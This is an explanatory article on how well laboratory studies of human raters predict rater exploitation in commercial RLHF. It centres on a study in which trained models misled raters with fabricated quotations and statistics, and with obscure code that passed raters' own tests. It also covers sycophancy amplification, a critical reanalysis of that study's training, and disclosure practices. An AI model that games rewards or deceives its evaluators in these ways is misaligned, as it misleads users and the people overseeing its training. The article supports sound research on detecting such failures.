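# How well laboratory studies of human raters predict what happens in commercial preference training

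## Background: how rater judgments train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people judge to be good. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score well on those predictions. The method became famous when OpenAI used it for InstructGPT and then ChatGPT in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats it as one part of post-training, a longer process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as math exercises.

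The people who compare the answers are raters; companies also call them annotators, labelers, contractors or AI trainers. Raters make mistakes, and a model can learn to gain approval through those mistakes instead of through better answers. This is called rater exploitation (the term does not refer to how companies treat their workers). Researchers measure it in laboratory studies, usually with recruited raters, a fixed time limit and one short training run. A production pipeline, the process by which a company collects judgments and trains a model it releases, can differ in all these ways. One needs to know how the training works to see which differences affect how well laboratory results predict production results.

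### From two answers to a trained model

Suppose a user writes that a shop raised the price of a coat by 20 percent, then took 20 percent off, and asks whether the coat therefore costs the same as before. The model has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which developers trained it on good question-and-answer examples to answer questions rather than merely continue the text. It produces two answers. One is short and says no, because a coat priced at 100 rises to 120, and taking off 20 percent of 120, which is 24, leaves 96. The other is friendly and fluent, agrees with the user, and claims that an equal rise and fall cancel out.

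A rater reads two answers and records which is better. This record is called a preference label. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers the chosen answer, but Lambert notes that even the early work that used an eight-point scale reduced the result to a plain choice before training on it. Labels are only relative, so if both answers are wrong, the less bad one is still recorded as the winner.

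The company gathers labels on many prompts and uses them to train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, altered to take a prompt and an answer and output a single number, the answer's score. Training adjusts the model until the gap between two answers' scores fits how often raters chose one over the other. At this stage, the reward model learns only from the raters' choices, without an answer key.

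In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty that grows as the policy's answer probabilities move away from those of the starting model, a distance usually measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the penalty keeps the policy out of regions where the reward model is unreliable. It protects less well against errors that the reward model makes on ordinary answers. If the friendly wrong answer about the coat scores higher than the correct one, the penalty slows the policy's drift toward the wrong answer but does not reverse that drift.

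According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), companies rarely run this sequence only once in production. They keep revising the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies. A training round is one cycle of collecting new labels on the current model's answers, updating the reward model and training the policy again.

### Three rewards

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three meanings of "reward" in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study in which raters with limited time checked answers from models before and after RLHF. The first is what the developers really want, here a correct statement about the price of the coat. The second is the reward that human raters give. The third is the reward model's score, which stands in for the raters because asking a person about every answer during training would cost too much. Measuring what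 the developers want is also expensive, because it takes an answer key, a full set of tests or careful experts without a time limit. A verdict from such a source is called a gold label.

The human reward differs from the wanted reward wherever raters make mistakes. Raters take shortcuts and overlook subtle errors, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, long, or flattering to the user's views. The usual measure of how often answers fool raters is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct.

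A different kind of gap separates the human reward from the reward model's score. A reward model has learned from a limited sample of choices, so it can give a high score to an answer that any rater would reject. In an older case with a cruder automatic score, a summarizer trained to maximize word overlap with reference summaries produced barely readable text. People can see this kind of failure and reject the output.

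Fooling people is harder for a policy than fooling the reward model, because the policy receives only the reward model's score during training. A trick must first raise that score and then also happen to work on people. It tends to work on both when the reward model has learned the raters' own weakness from their labels. If raters favor fluent agreement, for example, a reward model that fits their choices well will score fluent agreement highly, and a better fit makes this problem worse. A rising reward-model score therefore does not by itself show that the policy is exploiting raters. Showing that requires new human judgments and gold labels to check them against.

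### Patterned errors and their amplification

Rater exploitation therefore has two links. Raters err in a patterned way, and training finds the pattern and amplifies it.

Some raters will click the wrong button on the coat question, and with enough labels these accidents average out. But when errors are patterned because many raters lean the same way, collecting more labels only measures the lean more precisely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this argument about raters who work under stress. The paper is a hypothesis about stress, without data on it, but the statistical point holds for any shared tendency.

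In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) examine how a reward model learns one bias from raters, the preference for answers that endorse a user's false belief. They show that, when the reward model can match the raters' preferences exactly, the direction of its bias depends on the average log-odds with which raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. The strength of the raters' preference on each pair of answers therefore matters, as well as the number of pairs on which most raters prefer agreement. For example, if 55 percent of raters choose the agreeing answer on each of nine pairs, but only 1 percent do on a tenth, where the error is glaring, the reward model ends up favoring correction, because the nine mild preferences add up to about +1.8 in log-odds and the one strong rejection contributes about −4.6.

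To explain amplification, the same paper uses an exact result about the idealized training problem. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e* raised to the power β times its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. β stands for optimization pressure, and a weaker penalty means a larger β. Suppose the starting model wrongly agrees about the coat 20 percent of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every correcting one. With the same raters and labels, the trained policy agrees about 40 percent of the time when β is 1 and about 83 percent when β is 3. The result also depends on the starting model. If it wrongly agreed only once in a thousand answers, the trained policy would agree just 2 percent of the time with β at 3.

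Shapira and colleagues then tested whether real reward models behave like this. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. To apply optimization pressure, they drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, false agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favored it and fell on the others. So optimization increases flattery only where the reward already favors it. The 30 to 40 percent figure should not be generalized far, because it comes from prompts written to contain a false belief and answers generated to agree or correct, scored by public reward models rather than those of any particular company.

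A laboratory study may test either link or both. An experiment in which raters judge a fixed set of answers can reveal a patterned error, but not whether training amplifies it. The scoring experiment just described tests amplification without recruiting any raters. Wen and colleagues cover both links, since their raters judged answers from before and after training. The distinction matters for predicting what happens in production, where conditions can weaken one link and strengthen the other. A company might have more careful raters than the laboratory but also optimize much harder against the errors they still make.

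### Whose feedback

Only some of the judgments in a production pipeline come from people doing what laboratory raters do. Annotator feedback comes from paid raters who follow written guidelines. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that these labelers work in managed workplaces, often as crowdworkers or contractors.

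User feedback is the reaction of ordinary users: a thumbs-up, or a click on one of two answers shown side by side. Some companies train on these reactions and others use them only to evaluate models. Users have no guidelines, and they usually judge answers to questions they wrote themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that judging answers to one's own questions leads to more flattery. The person who asked about the coat already believes, wrongly, that the price is unchanged, so an answer that agrees looks right to them, whereas a separate rater may not share the mistake.

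The remaining source is an AI judge, a language model that compares the answers in a rater's place. AI judges are cheap to scale up, but the policy may inherit their biases, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns. Outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI labels used to train the latest models. A study of paid raters is directly relevant to annotator feedback. It may also be relevant to an AI judge that developers trained to imitate such raters, but that would need separate evidence.

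### When a laboratory result carries over

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether laboratory findings hold outside the laboratory. Campbell and Stanley's guide from the 1960s, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, distinguishes internal from external validity. Internal validity concerns whether the change the researchers made caused the effect. For example, if raters accept more wrong answers after RLHF, the training may be the cause, or the raters may have happened to get harder questions. External validity concerns which other people, settings, treatments and measurements the effect extends to. The two can conflict. Giving every rater the same few minutes makes two groups easier to compare, but may make both groups less like people at work.

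Ecological validity is how far the conditions of a study match the setting that its result is supposed to describe, in the respects that affect the result. It is close to external validity. Kvavilashvili and Ellis, in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, doubt that psychology needed a second term at all. What the term can add is a definite target. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, complain that researchers appeal to a "real world" that nobody has defined, and ask them to name the context they mean. For rater studies the context is a production pipeline, and preferably a particular company's at a particular time. (Egon Brunswik, who coined the term, used it for something else, the correlation between a perceptual cue and the object it indicates. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and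 “Ecological Validity”*, regards both uses as legitimate.)

Schmuckler (2026), in *Ecological Validity*, describes researchers using the term "ecological validity" as a "checkbox" for their own work and a "cudgel" against other people's. Judging it by appearance can mislead, because a study can look artificial and still carry over very well. In 1897 Adolf Jost had people learn lists of nonsense syllables. They recalled three times as much when they spread 24 repetitions over twelve days as when they packed them into three. Later researchers found broadly the same advantage for schoolchildren learning spelling and for postal workers learning to type postcodes. The result carried over from nonsense syllables because the effect did not depend on meaning.

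The laboratory room itself can distort a study's results. Young children become more anxious in an unfamiliar laboratory and show less of their social ability, so a researcher who wants to know how they behave at home will get the wrong answer, even if the toys are natural. The same room is suitable for studying how children react to a strange place.

A study's resemblance to everyday life does not guarantee its ecological validity. Some memory researchers asked people to post a card or make a phone call at a set time during their daily lives. Kvavilashvili and Ellis question the ecological validity of such studies because the researchers could not control whether participants used reminders, or whether they remembered the task but did not bother to do it.

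The same test applies to each condition of a rater study separately. Replacing a data vendor's software with a plain laboratory screen does no harm if raters reach the same verdicts on both. A ten-second limit is harmful if it leads a rater to accept that the coat costs the same as before, when two minutes would have been enough for that rater to work out that it now costs 96.

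## The main laboratory study and its reanalysis

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing people without making it better at its task. They checked raters' verdicts on answers the model gave before and after training against gold labels. The study appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. That December, three researchers who had tried to build on its code reported serious faults in the training.

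The study's relevance to production depends on whether its training was ordinary. Earlier researchers had made models misleading on purpose, through prompts, deceptive training examples or rewards with built-in loopholes. Wen and colleagues study what they call "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", and argue that it emerges from standard practice. If they are right, a company that follows standard practice should expect it too.

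### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. The policy received a text, a question and two possible answers, chose one and wrote an argument for it. The gold labels came with the collection. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had people answer the questions without a time limit, paid them a 50-cent bonus when they matched the majority, and removed workers whose accuracy fell below 75 percent in any round.

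The programming task used APPS, a collection of coding problems with tests. The policy wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests.

Both policies were small models. The reading policy was the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and the programming policy was a model from the DeepSeek-Coder family. Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned the reading model on 531 examples and the programming model on 2,148. They then ran reinforcement learning on 8,525 questions and 2,165 coding problems.

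They trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 judged arguments about QuALITY questions. The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put their own questions to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. For programming, they used no reward model. They rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, a weak check that stood in for a rater with little time to write tests.

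These choices limit the comparison with production. Chatbot Arena votes are user feedback, and the programming run involved no human preferences, so only the task-specific reward model learned from recruited raters. The people who judged the final answers had also supplied none of the training labels, so a trick that scored well with the reward model or got past two automatic tests still had to work on new people. In a production pipeline, by contrast, the same workforce may supply labels round after round.

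### The raters

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork. They were teachers, writers, editors and college students, all native English speakers with experience in reading and question-answering. Each person trained by judging ten arguments. The researchers then dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and kept 35.

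For the programming task, the researchers hired 20 people, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience, and had each judge ten programs. They kept ten people after dropping those who cheated, for instance by submitting text in the style of ChatGPT, and those who were careless, for instance by writing a test in the wrong format and then marking the program wrong. In both tasks, the screening probably lowered the false positive rates, because it removed some of the people who were easiest to fool.

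Raters on the reading task had three minutes for each argument. They saw the question, both answers, the model's argument and the text. They picked an answer with 75 or 100 percent confidence, or chose "not sure", and wrote down a reason. Raters on the programming task had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. The interface blocked copying so that they couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT.

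Wen and colleagues assigned the problems at random and never gave a rater the same problem twice. Raters did not know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. For each comparison, the researchers drew 200 matched questions, 100 that both versions of the model answered correctly and 100 that both answered incorrectly. They added 50 that only one version answered correctly, and reweighted the results to reflect the average question. The matched questions rule out the possibility that a higher false positive rate arose merely because the model after RLHF failed on questions where errors are harder to spot.

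### More wrong answers accepted

After training, raters accepted a larger share of the wrong answers in all three runs.

| Task and training reward | False positive rate before RLHF | False positive rate after RLHF | Raters who made more errors after RLHF | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% | 0.003 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% | 0.003 |
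| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% | 0.049 |

The last two columns concern each rater's overall error rate and are included to check whether a few gullible people produced the whole effect. The p-value is the probability of seeing an average change at least this large if training had made no difference to the raters. The programming result is based on ten people, and its p-value is only just below the customary threshold of 0.05.

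The models did not get better at the tasks in the meantime. With the general reward model, accuracy on the reading task fell from about 52 percent to about 50 percent, which is what random guessing between two options would achieve.

On the programming task, raters did not try less hard on the trained model's answers. They spent an average of 558 seconds on programs the model wrote after RLHF, compared with 540 on those it wrote before, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the later programs. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes in both conditions. This is weaker evidence of equal effort than it seems, because people who always run out of time can read more or less carefully without changing the recorded time.

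On the reading task, raters also accepted more wrong answers with 100 percent confidence after the model's training. On the programming task, most of the additional mistakes were made with 75 percent confidence. Wen and colleagues suspect that the programmers knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. A company that discarded low-confidence verdicts would therefore have caught more of the new errors in programming than in reading.

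### How the wrong answers persuaded people

In one reading question, the choice was whether redirecting funds to open-access journals could improve publications overall or bring publishers more money. Both versions of the model wrongly chose more money for publishers. Before RLHF, the model's argument relied on publishers spending subscription income that they would no longer receive. After RLHF, its argument included what looked like a quotation from the text, with many statistics, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. A rater agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. Even if real, the figures would concern national economies, not publishers' income.

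The untrained model invented evidence too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. It also contradicted itself, for instance by defending one answer and then drifting into defending the other. The trained model defended one answer throughout, selected passages that seemed to support it, and made subtler reasoning errors.

In programming, the model's wrong programs were harder to read after training. They had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces into which programmers divide their code. Raters who could not follow a program had to rely on their own tests, usually three to five. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of these tests, while the untrained model's typically failed the first. Raters also tended to look for familiar bugs, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these.

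In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8 percent of the APPS tests but every test the raters wrote. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its clear layout let raters find the error, and they rejected it.

### A run with the true reward

To find out whether the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues trained more models with rewards based on the gold labels. A reading answer earned a reward only if it was correct, and a program only if it passed all its tests. People then judged the models' answers to 160 questions chosen at random from the original 250.

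Correctness rose, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate grew much less than under the flawed rewards. Wen and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to exploit human weaknesses from the flawed rewards.

This comparison is fair for programming, but for reading it changes both how correctness is judged and whether persuasive arguments are rewarded. The gold-label reward depended only on which answer the policy chose. The arguments stayed unconvincing, and raters often chose "not sure". A policy that is not rewarded for arguing well will fool fewer people even if its choices are no more accurate. A closer control would also have rewarded good arguments, but only when they supported correct answers.

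### Faults in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) describe how they came to doubt the training. They had planned to reuse the code to study feedback from AI judges. When they reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, the reward model's score rose while accuracy slipped, as expected. But their trained policies gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Wen and colleagues had not known that the fine-tuned model they released, from before reinforcement learning, already answered B in 88.5 percent of cases.

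A possible explanation is in the code, which cut the text after 482 tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, put the median length of QuALITY's science-fiction stories at about 7,000 tokens, so the policy saw roughly the first 7 percent of a typical story. Llama 2 could accept 4,096 tokens, which is too few for the whole of such a story but more than eight times what it received.

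Chandna and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each shortened text still held enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o answered no for 88.6 percent of the training questions and 86.4 percent of the validation questions. This is one model's estimate, though GPT-4o answered 95 and 92 percent of the questions correctly, respectively, when given the full texts. The estimate is also consistent with reports from human readers in Pang and colleagues' study, where about three-quarters or more of the questions required at least a long paragraph or two of context, which can lie anywhere in a story.

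The reward models had even less information than the policy. When they scored an answer, they received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the text. The task-specific reward model was also trained without it. On most questions, the policy could not work out the correct answer and the reward model could not recognize it, but an argument with a convincing tone could still earn a high score.

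Chandna and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that hacking the reward model was the only effective option left. The wording of a question sometimes reveals the answer, and people in Khan and colleagues' study who saw only the question and two options were right 60 percent of the time. Correctness also improved when Wen and colleagues trained on gold labels. If that run used the same shortened texts, the policy could learn something about which answers tend to be right, but it could hardly have learned this from a reward model that didn't have the text.

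The programming run had milder problems. It truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit may encourage dense code, which is harder to check, so the limit could explain some of the loss of readability. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if the limits explained most of its effect.

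### The repaired run

They reran the reading experiment with the general reward model after making three changes. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full text. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which had 8 billion parameters and a 128,000-token context window. They also gave the policy new prompts, which included an instruction to reason before choosing an answer and a description of a check that marked each quotation as verified or unverified.

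Accuracy now rose from 49 percent to 72 percent, along with the reward model's score. (The training curve in the appendix rises from 36 percent to 70 percent.) The policy also stopped giving the same letter every time.

Because so much had changed, Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes one change to see what it contributed. They kept the new model and prompts, but shortened the policy's text again and withheld it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of a rising score with falling accuracy did not return.

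| Model and prompts | Text available | Accuracy before and after | Score up, accuracy down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Llama 2 | Opening for the policy, none for the reward model | About 52% to about 50% | Yes |
| New, Llama 3.1 | Opening for the policy, none for the reward model | Close to chance after training | No |
| New, Llama 3.1 | Full text for both | 49% to 72% | No |
| Original, Llama 2 | Full text for both | Not run | Unknown |

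The two Llama 3.1 runs isolate the effect of the text. The policy learned to answer correctly with the text but learned very little without it. This is good evidence that the original training could not have taught the task.

The evidence about what caused the original pattern is weaker. Chandna and colleagues attribute it entirely to the missing text, but in their own ablation the pattern disappeared while the text was still missing. Either the new model or the new prompts must have removed it, and they did not test these separately. The quotation check is one possible explanation. If a reward model can detect that a quotation is unverified, inventing quotations earns less reward, even when the reward model has no access to the story. Running Llama 2 on full stories would settle whether missing text was necessary, but this was impossible for most stories because they exceed Llama 2's limit.

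Chandna and colleagues conclude more modestly elsewhere that the result is fragile. If a newer model or slightly more realistic prompts are enough to remove it, there is reason to doubt that it would appear in other models or in production.

Their budget allowed only one run with full texts at a time, and each took about three days on eight A100 processors. They did not rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward model, though they expect the same faults to matter there.

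They also recruited no raters, so they did not measure the most important number, the false positive rate for the repaired model. That rate can rise even while the number of wrong answers falls. Suppose that raters judged 1,000 answers from the repaired model before training and 1,000 after, and that the false positive rate rose as it did in the original run, from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. Before training, 510 answers would be wrong and raters would accept 238 of them. After training, 280 would be wrong and raters would accept 197. The model would have become much more persuasive when wrong, even though raters accepted fewer errors. By the same arithmetic, accepted errors in the original run would rise from 224 to 351.

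Chandna and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that a policy must generally exploit the reward model before it can exploit people. That is reasonable, but they count a run as exploitation only if accuracy falls. A policy can learn persuasive tricks while its accuracy improves, and their curves would not show this.

### The reply from Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues answered in a section of the forum version of the reanalysis. They say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design of a "model organism", a system in which researchers create a problem under controlled conditions to examine it. They did not prompt the policy to deceive, fine-tune it on deception or explicitly reward deception. They consider the step from fooling a flawed reward model to fooling people large enough for the result to count as unintended.

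The published paper, however, presents the training as a standard RLHF pipeline and contrasts it with studies that use brittle rewards. Chandna and colleagues say it does not mention the shortened texts or the missing story, which is partly why they regard both as bugs. Wen and colleagues have some evidence that their model differs from a deliberately deceptive one. Earlier researchers had trained a detector that used a model's internal activations to identify wrong programs, and it was almost perfect on a model with a planted backdoor. A similar detector did little better than chance on the RLHF model. This shows that the two models differ, but the RLHF model could still be the product of unusual training.

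The researchers' intentions matter little for predicting production, because a missing story trains the policy in the same way whether someone left it out by accident or by design. The prediction depends on whether production pipelines have the same gap, and the reply contains two arguments that they do.

One argument is that truncation is common. Popular software for reinforcement learning, such as the trlx library, shortens texts, and many companies may lack the computing power to train on long ones, though OpenAI and Anthropic may have enough. This argument restricts the result to companies that train on severely shortened texts, which probably excludes those that make the most widely used models. Developers who use such software also do not have to remove more than 90 percent of a story.

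The other argument concerns the reward model. Wen and colleagues withheld the story to imitate real raters, who have limited time and cannot check a long source for every answer. They point to two earlier studies in which judges had no access to the story, one by Khan and colleagues and the other by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

Khan and colleagues gave judges a tool that marked whether each quotation really came from the story. Some judges questioned a single AI adviser that had read the story and argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. These judges were right 78 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people with no adviser. With two advisers arguing for opposite answers, judges were right 88 percent of the time. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were right 74 percent of the time with a single human adviser and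 84 percent with two opposing ones. People who cannot read the source can thus do far better than chance if they have some way to test what they are told, which the reward models did not have.

They also differed from the raters in Wen and colleagues' own experiment, who had the text on the screen. Three minutes is too short to read a long story but long enough to look for a quotation. A reward model without any text can stand in for a rater who never opens the source, but it is a poor substitute for one who checks in a hurry, as the raters in the experiment did.

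### The evidence for each link

The faults in the training code do not affect the human measurements, which are still evidence that raters make systematic errors, the first link in rater exploitation. The raters did not know where each answer came from, the gold labels did not depend on the training, and the matched questions controlled for correctness. Careful, screened raters, given three minutes and the source text, accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the trained reading models.

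That finding is about those particular answers under those conditions. The raters judged one answer at a time as right or wrong, whereas a preference label compares two. In a comparison, a convincing wrong answer has to beat another answer, which may be correct. Wen and colleagues note that other forms of feedback might be less prone to the problem, and that they did not test raters of different ability.

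The second link, amplification through training, is in doubt for the reading task because the training gave the policy so little opportunity to gain approval by being right. Khan and colleagues' study suggests how much this opportunity matters. Selecting a single adviser's arguments for persuasiveness made AI judges less accurate, but doing the same for two opposing advisers made the judges more accurate, because persuasive advisers gained a larger advantage from defending the correct answer. The single adviser had read the whole story, but it had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so better arguments could not make it more truthful. The reading policy was in a similar position, because on most questions it had to defend an answer and could not find out from the shortened text which one was right.

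A production pipeline that supplies the full source removes that obstacle, and the jump to 72 percent suggests that training can then improve accuracy considerably. But some problems are too hard for the policy even with the full text, and the reward model may not recognize a wrong answer to them. The programming run is closer to that case. Its policy could see most of the problems in full, yet people mistook its wrong programs for correct ones more often after training. However, the policy learned from two easy tests rather than from human preferences, and only ten people judged the results, so the run gives limited support for amplification in ordinary preference training.

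## Finding out what production pipelines do

The dispute over the reading experiment is partly about what companies do, since Wen and colleagues argued that commercial training often has the same gaps as theirs. The largest developers keep their records private, so outsiders have to work out what they do from research papers, official forms, advertisements, leaks and interviews.

These sources differ in reliability. The people who wrote them may have seen only one part of the pipeline or had reasons to leave parts out. Even when a source is accurate, readers can wrongly assume that the ratings it describes were used to train the model, that the practice continues, or that the company's other projects work the same way.

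### What developers choose to publish

Developers know their own pipelines best, but they choose which parts to describe. Their research papers give the most detail. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper includes its instructions to raters, and Anthropic described its own in research from the same year. Such papers can also include the number of raters and how often they agreed. However, they can be out of date, because developers do not have to announce when they change their methods.

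Some developers have also released preference labels, as Anthropic did with its 2022 research. Outsiders can check these labels, for instance by having experts establish gold labels for a sample and counting how often the raters chose a wrong answer over a correct one. But Anthropic's records contain only the two conversations and the rater's choice, so they don't show how long the rater took or which labels the company threw away. The answers also came from a 2022 model, and raters who spotted its mistakes might miss a later model's subtler ones.

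A system card, the report that a developer issues with a new model, is more current but much vaguer. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has collected the relevant passages for several companies. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* covers o3, a 2025 model. In the o3 system card, OpenAI mentions information that users, "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". This wording covers both people who write example answers and people who choose between two answers, but only the second group produces preference labels.

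Anthropic was more specific about Claude 4, also from 2025. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company describing crowd workers who help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". This is good evidence that hired people still compared answers for Anthropic in 2025, but weaker evidence that their choices trained a reward model, because the list also includes safety evaluation, and measuring a model can count as helping to improve it.

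### Transparency scores and disclosure laws

The Stanford reports belong to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average fell to about 40 points, from 58 the year before. The researchers had rewritten the indicators and added companies, so the averages are not strictly comparable, but some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed earlier.

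Three indicators concern the people who produce training data. A company earns one point for naming its five largest sources of new human-generated data, one for disclosing the instructions those people receive, and one for disclosing their pay, location and labor protections. OpenAI scored zero on all three for o3, as did Anthropic for Claude 4.

Both companies received zeros, but Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI. OpenAI's entries read "Not disclosed". Anthropic stated that it gets human-generated data from internal teams and various outside vendors, and that further details are proprietary. It also published standards for the well-being of crowd workers, but it missed the third point because it did not disclose their pay. Stanford CRFM knew of the instructions in Anthropic's older research but withheld the point for instructions because it was unclear whether the company still used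 them.

A point can also mean less than it seems to. Scores for data labor rose in 2024 partly because several companies clarified that they used no human labor. Under the 2025 rules, a company can earn the point for labor practices by disclosing that it does not know what they are. In the individual reports, the researchers print an invented example of a good disclosure beside each question, which readers could mistake for the company's own answer. One example describes an annotation team in the United States that earns $20 an hour.

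The Index depends heavily on companies' cooperation. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports, while the researchers compiled the reports on six others, including Anthropic. The Index also dates quickly. The edition published in December 2025 assessed o3, and OpenAI put GPT-5.2 on the European market on December 11 that month.

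Even a perfect score on the three indicators would leave out most of the information needed for a comparison with laboratory studies, because none of them covers how long raters have for each item, the rules for rejecting bad labels, or the share of the reward that comes from people.

Disclosure laws have the same gap. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. OpenAI's completed form, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), has sections for public datasets, licensed and other private data, web crawling, user data and synthetic data, but no field for raters, their instructions or their working conditions. Human-made data appears in a final section for other sources, where OpenAI states in two sentences that it and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks and that experienced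 professionals, for example, helped create data that represents knowledge work.

The section on user data is somewhat more informative. OpenAI said it had not trained GPT-5.2 on people's interactions with that model, but may have used interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex. It did not say whether these interactions included reactions such as a thumbs-up. The summary is dated July 30, 2026, more than seven months after the model's release.

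A form that records data by volume is also poorly suited to preference labels. OpenAI ticked the highest box for text, more than 10 trillion tokens. A million comparisons of 1,000 tokens each would be a billion tokens, at most 0.01 percent of that total, so a company could double its preference data or stop using it and still tick the same box.

California's AB 2013, passed in 2024 and in effect since January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of the datasets they used to train a generative model. For labeled data, they must describe the types of labels. The law does not require them to disclose who made the labels, how much time the labelers had or how their work was checked. A developer could apparently comply by writing that some of its data consists of preference comparisons.

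### Court and securities filings

Legal documents can contain facts that a company would never volunteer, but each has a narrow purpose. Raters have sued data vendors over pay and their classification as contractors. A complaint in such a case gives one side's allegations, and the lawyers who draft it choose facts that support a claim for wages, so it is more likely to describe unpaid hours than how often raters agreed with each other. Sworn testimony and internal documents that a court orders a company to produce deserve more trust, but they usually concern the years in dispute, which may be long past when the public sees them.

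Registration documents are worth checking because investors can sue a company that sells shares to the public over false or misleading statements in them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is mostly about the shares and who will control the company. It also includes a warning that the information is incomplete and may change.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the filing under 35 headings, on subjects such as finances, governance, computing power, competition and regulation. None is about raters or human data. This is only weak evidence that the filing contains little on the subject, because Mowshowitz skipped passages that seemed technical or routine, which could easily include a short remark about data suppliers. A filing of this kind might name an important supplier or give the cost of human data, but it would probably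 not include details such as raters' time limits, which are of little use to investors.

### Google's raters: training or measurement?

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on internal guidance for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, who rated answers from Google's Gemini models. The contractors had been free to skip prompts far outside their expertise. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which summarized the report, Google told them to stop skipping such prompts and instead rate the parts they understood and note what they did not know.

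This looks like strong evidence of conditions that make models more likely to learn to exploit raters' errors. A rater who knows no medicine can judge whether a medical answer is fluent and well organized but not whether it is right.

Google's response undercuts that reading. According to Engadget, the company said the contractors' ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. It took the same position in September 2025, when the Guardian published an investigation of GlobalLogic's raters. In the statement reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), Google describes the ratings as one of many aggregated data points for measuring how well its systems work, and says they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

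If that is accurate, a GlobalLogic rater who accepts a wrong answer introduces an error into a measurement, but no reward model is trained on the mistake. The rater would then have the same role as the raters in Wen and colleagues' study. The GlobalLogic raters' working conditions would be evidence about how Google evaluates Gemini, but outsiders would still not know whose preferences train it.

Google's statement calls for caution because the company was answering criticism of its raters' qualifications and had an interest in playing down their influence. The word "directly" also makes the statement compatible with ordinary RLHF, in which preference labels affect the policy only through the reward model. Google's reference to measurement suggests it simply meant that it uses these ratings for evaluation, but the statement does not exclude using them to build or adjust an automatic judge.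 Google repeated its position nine months later, which makes a careless first answer less likely. The GlobalLogic ratings were probably mainly for evaluation, and their indirect uses are unknown.

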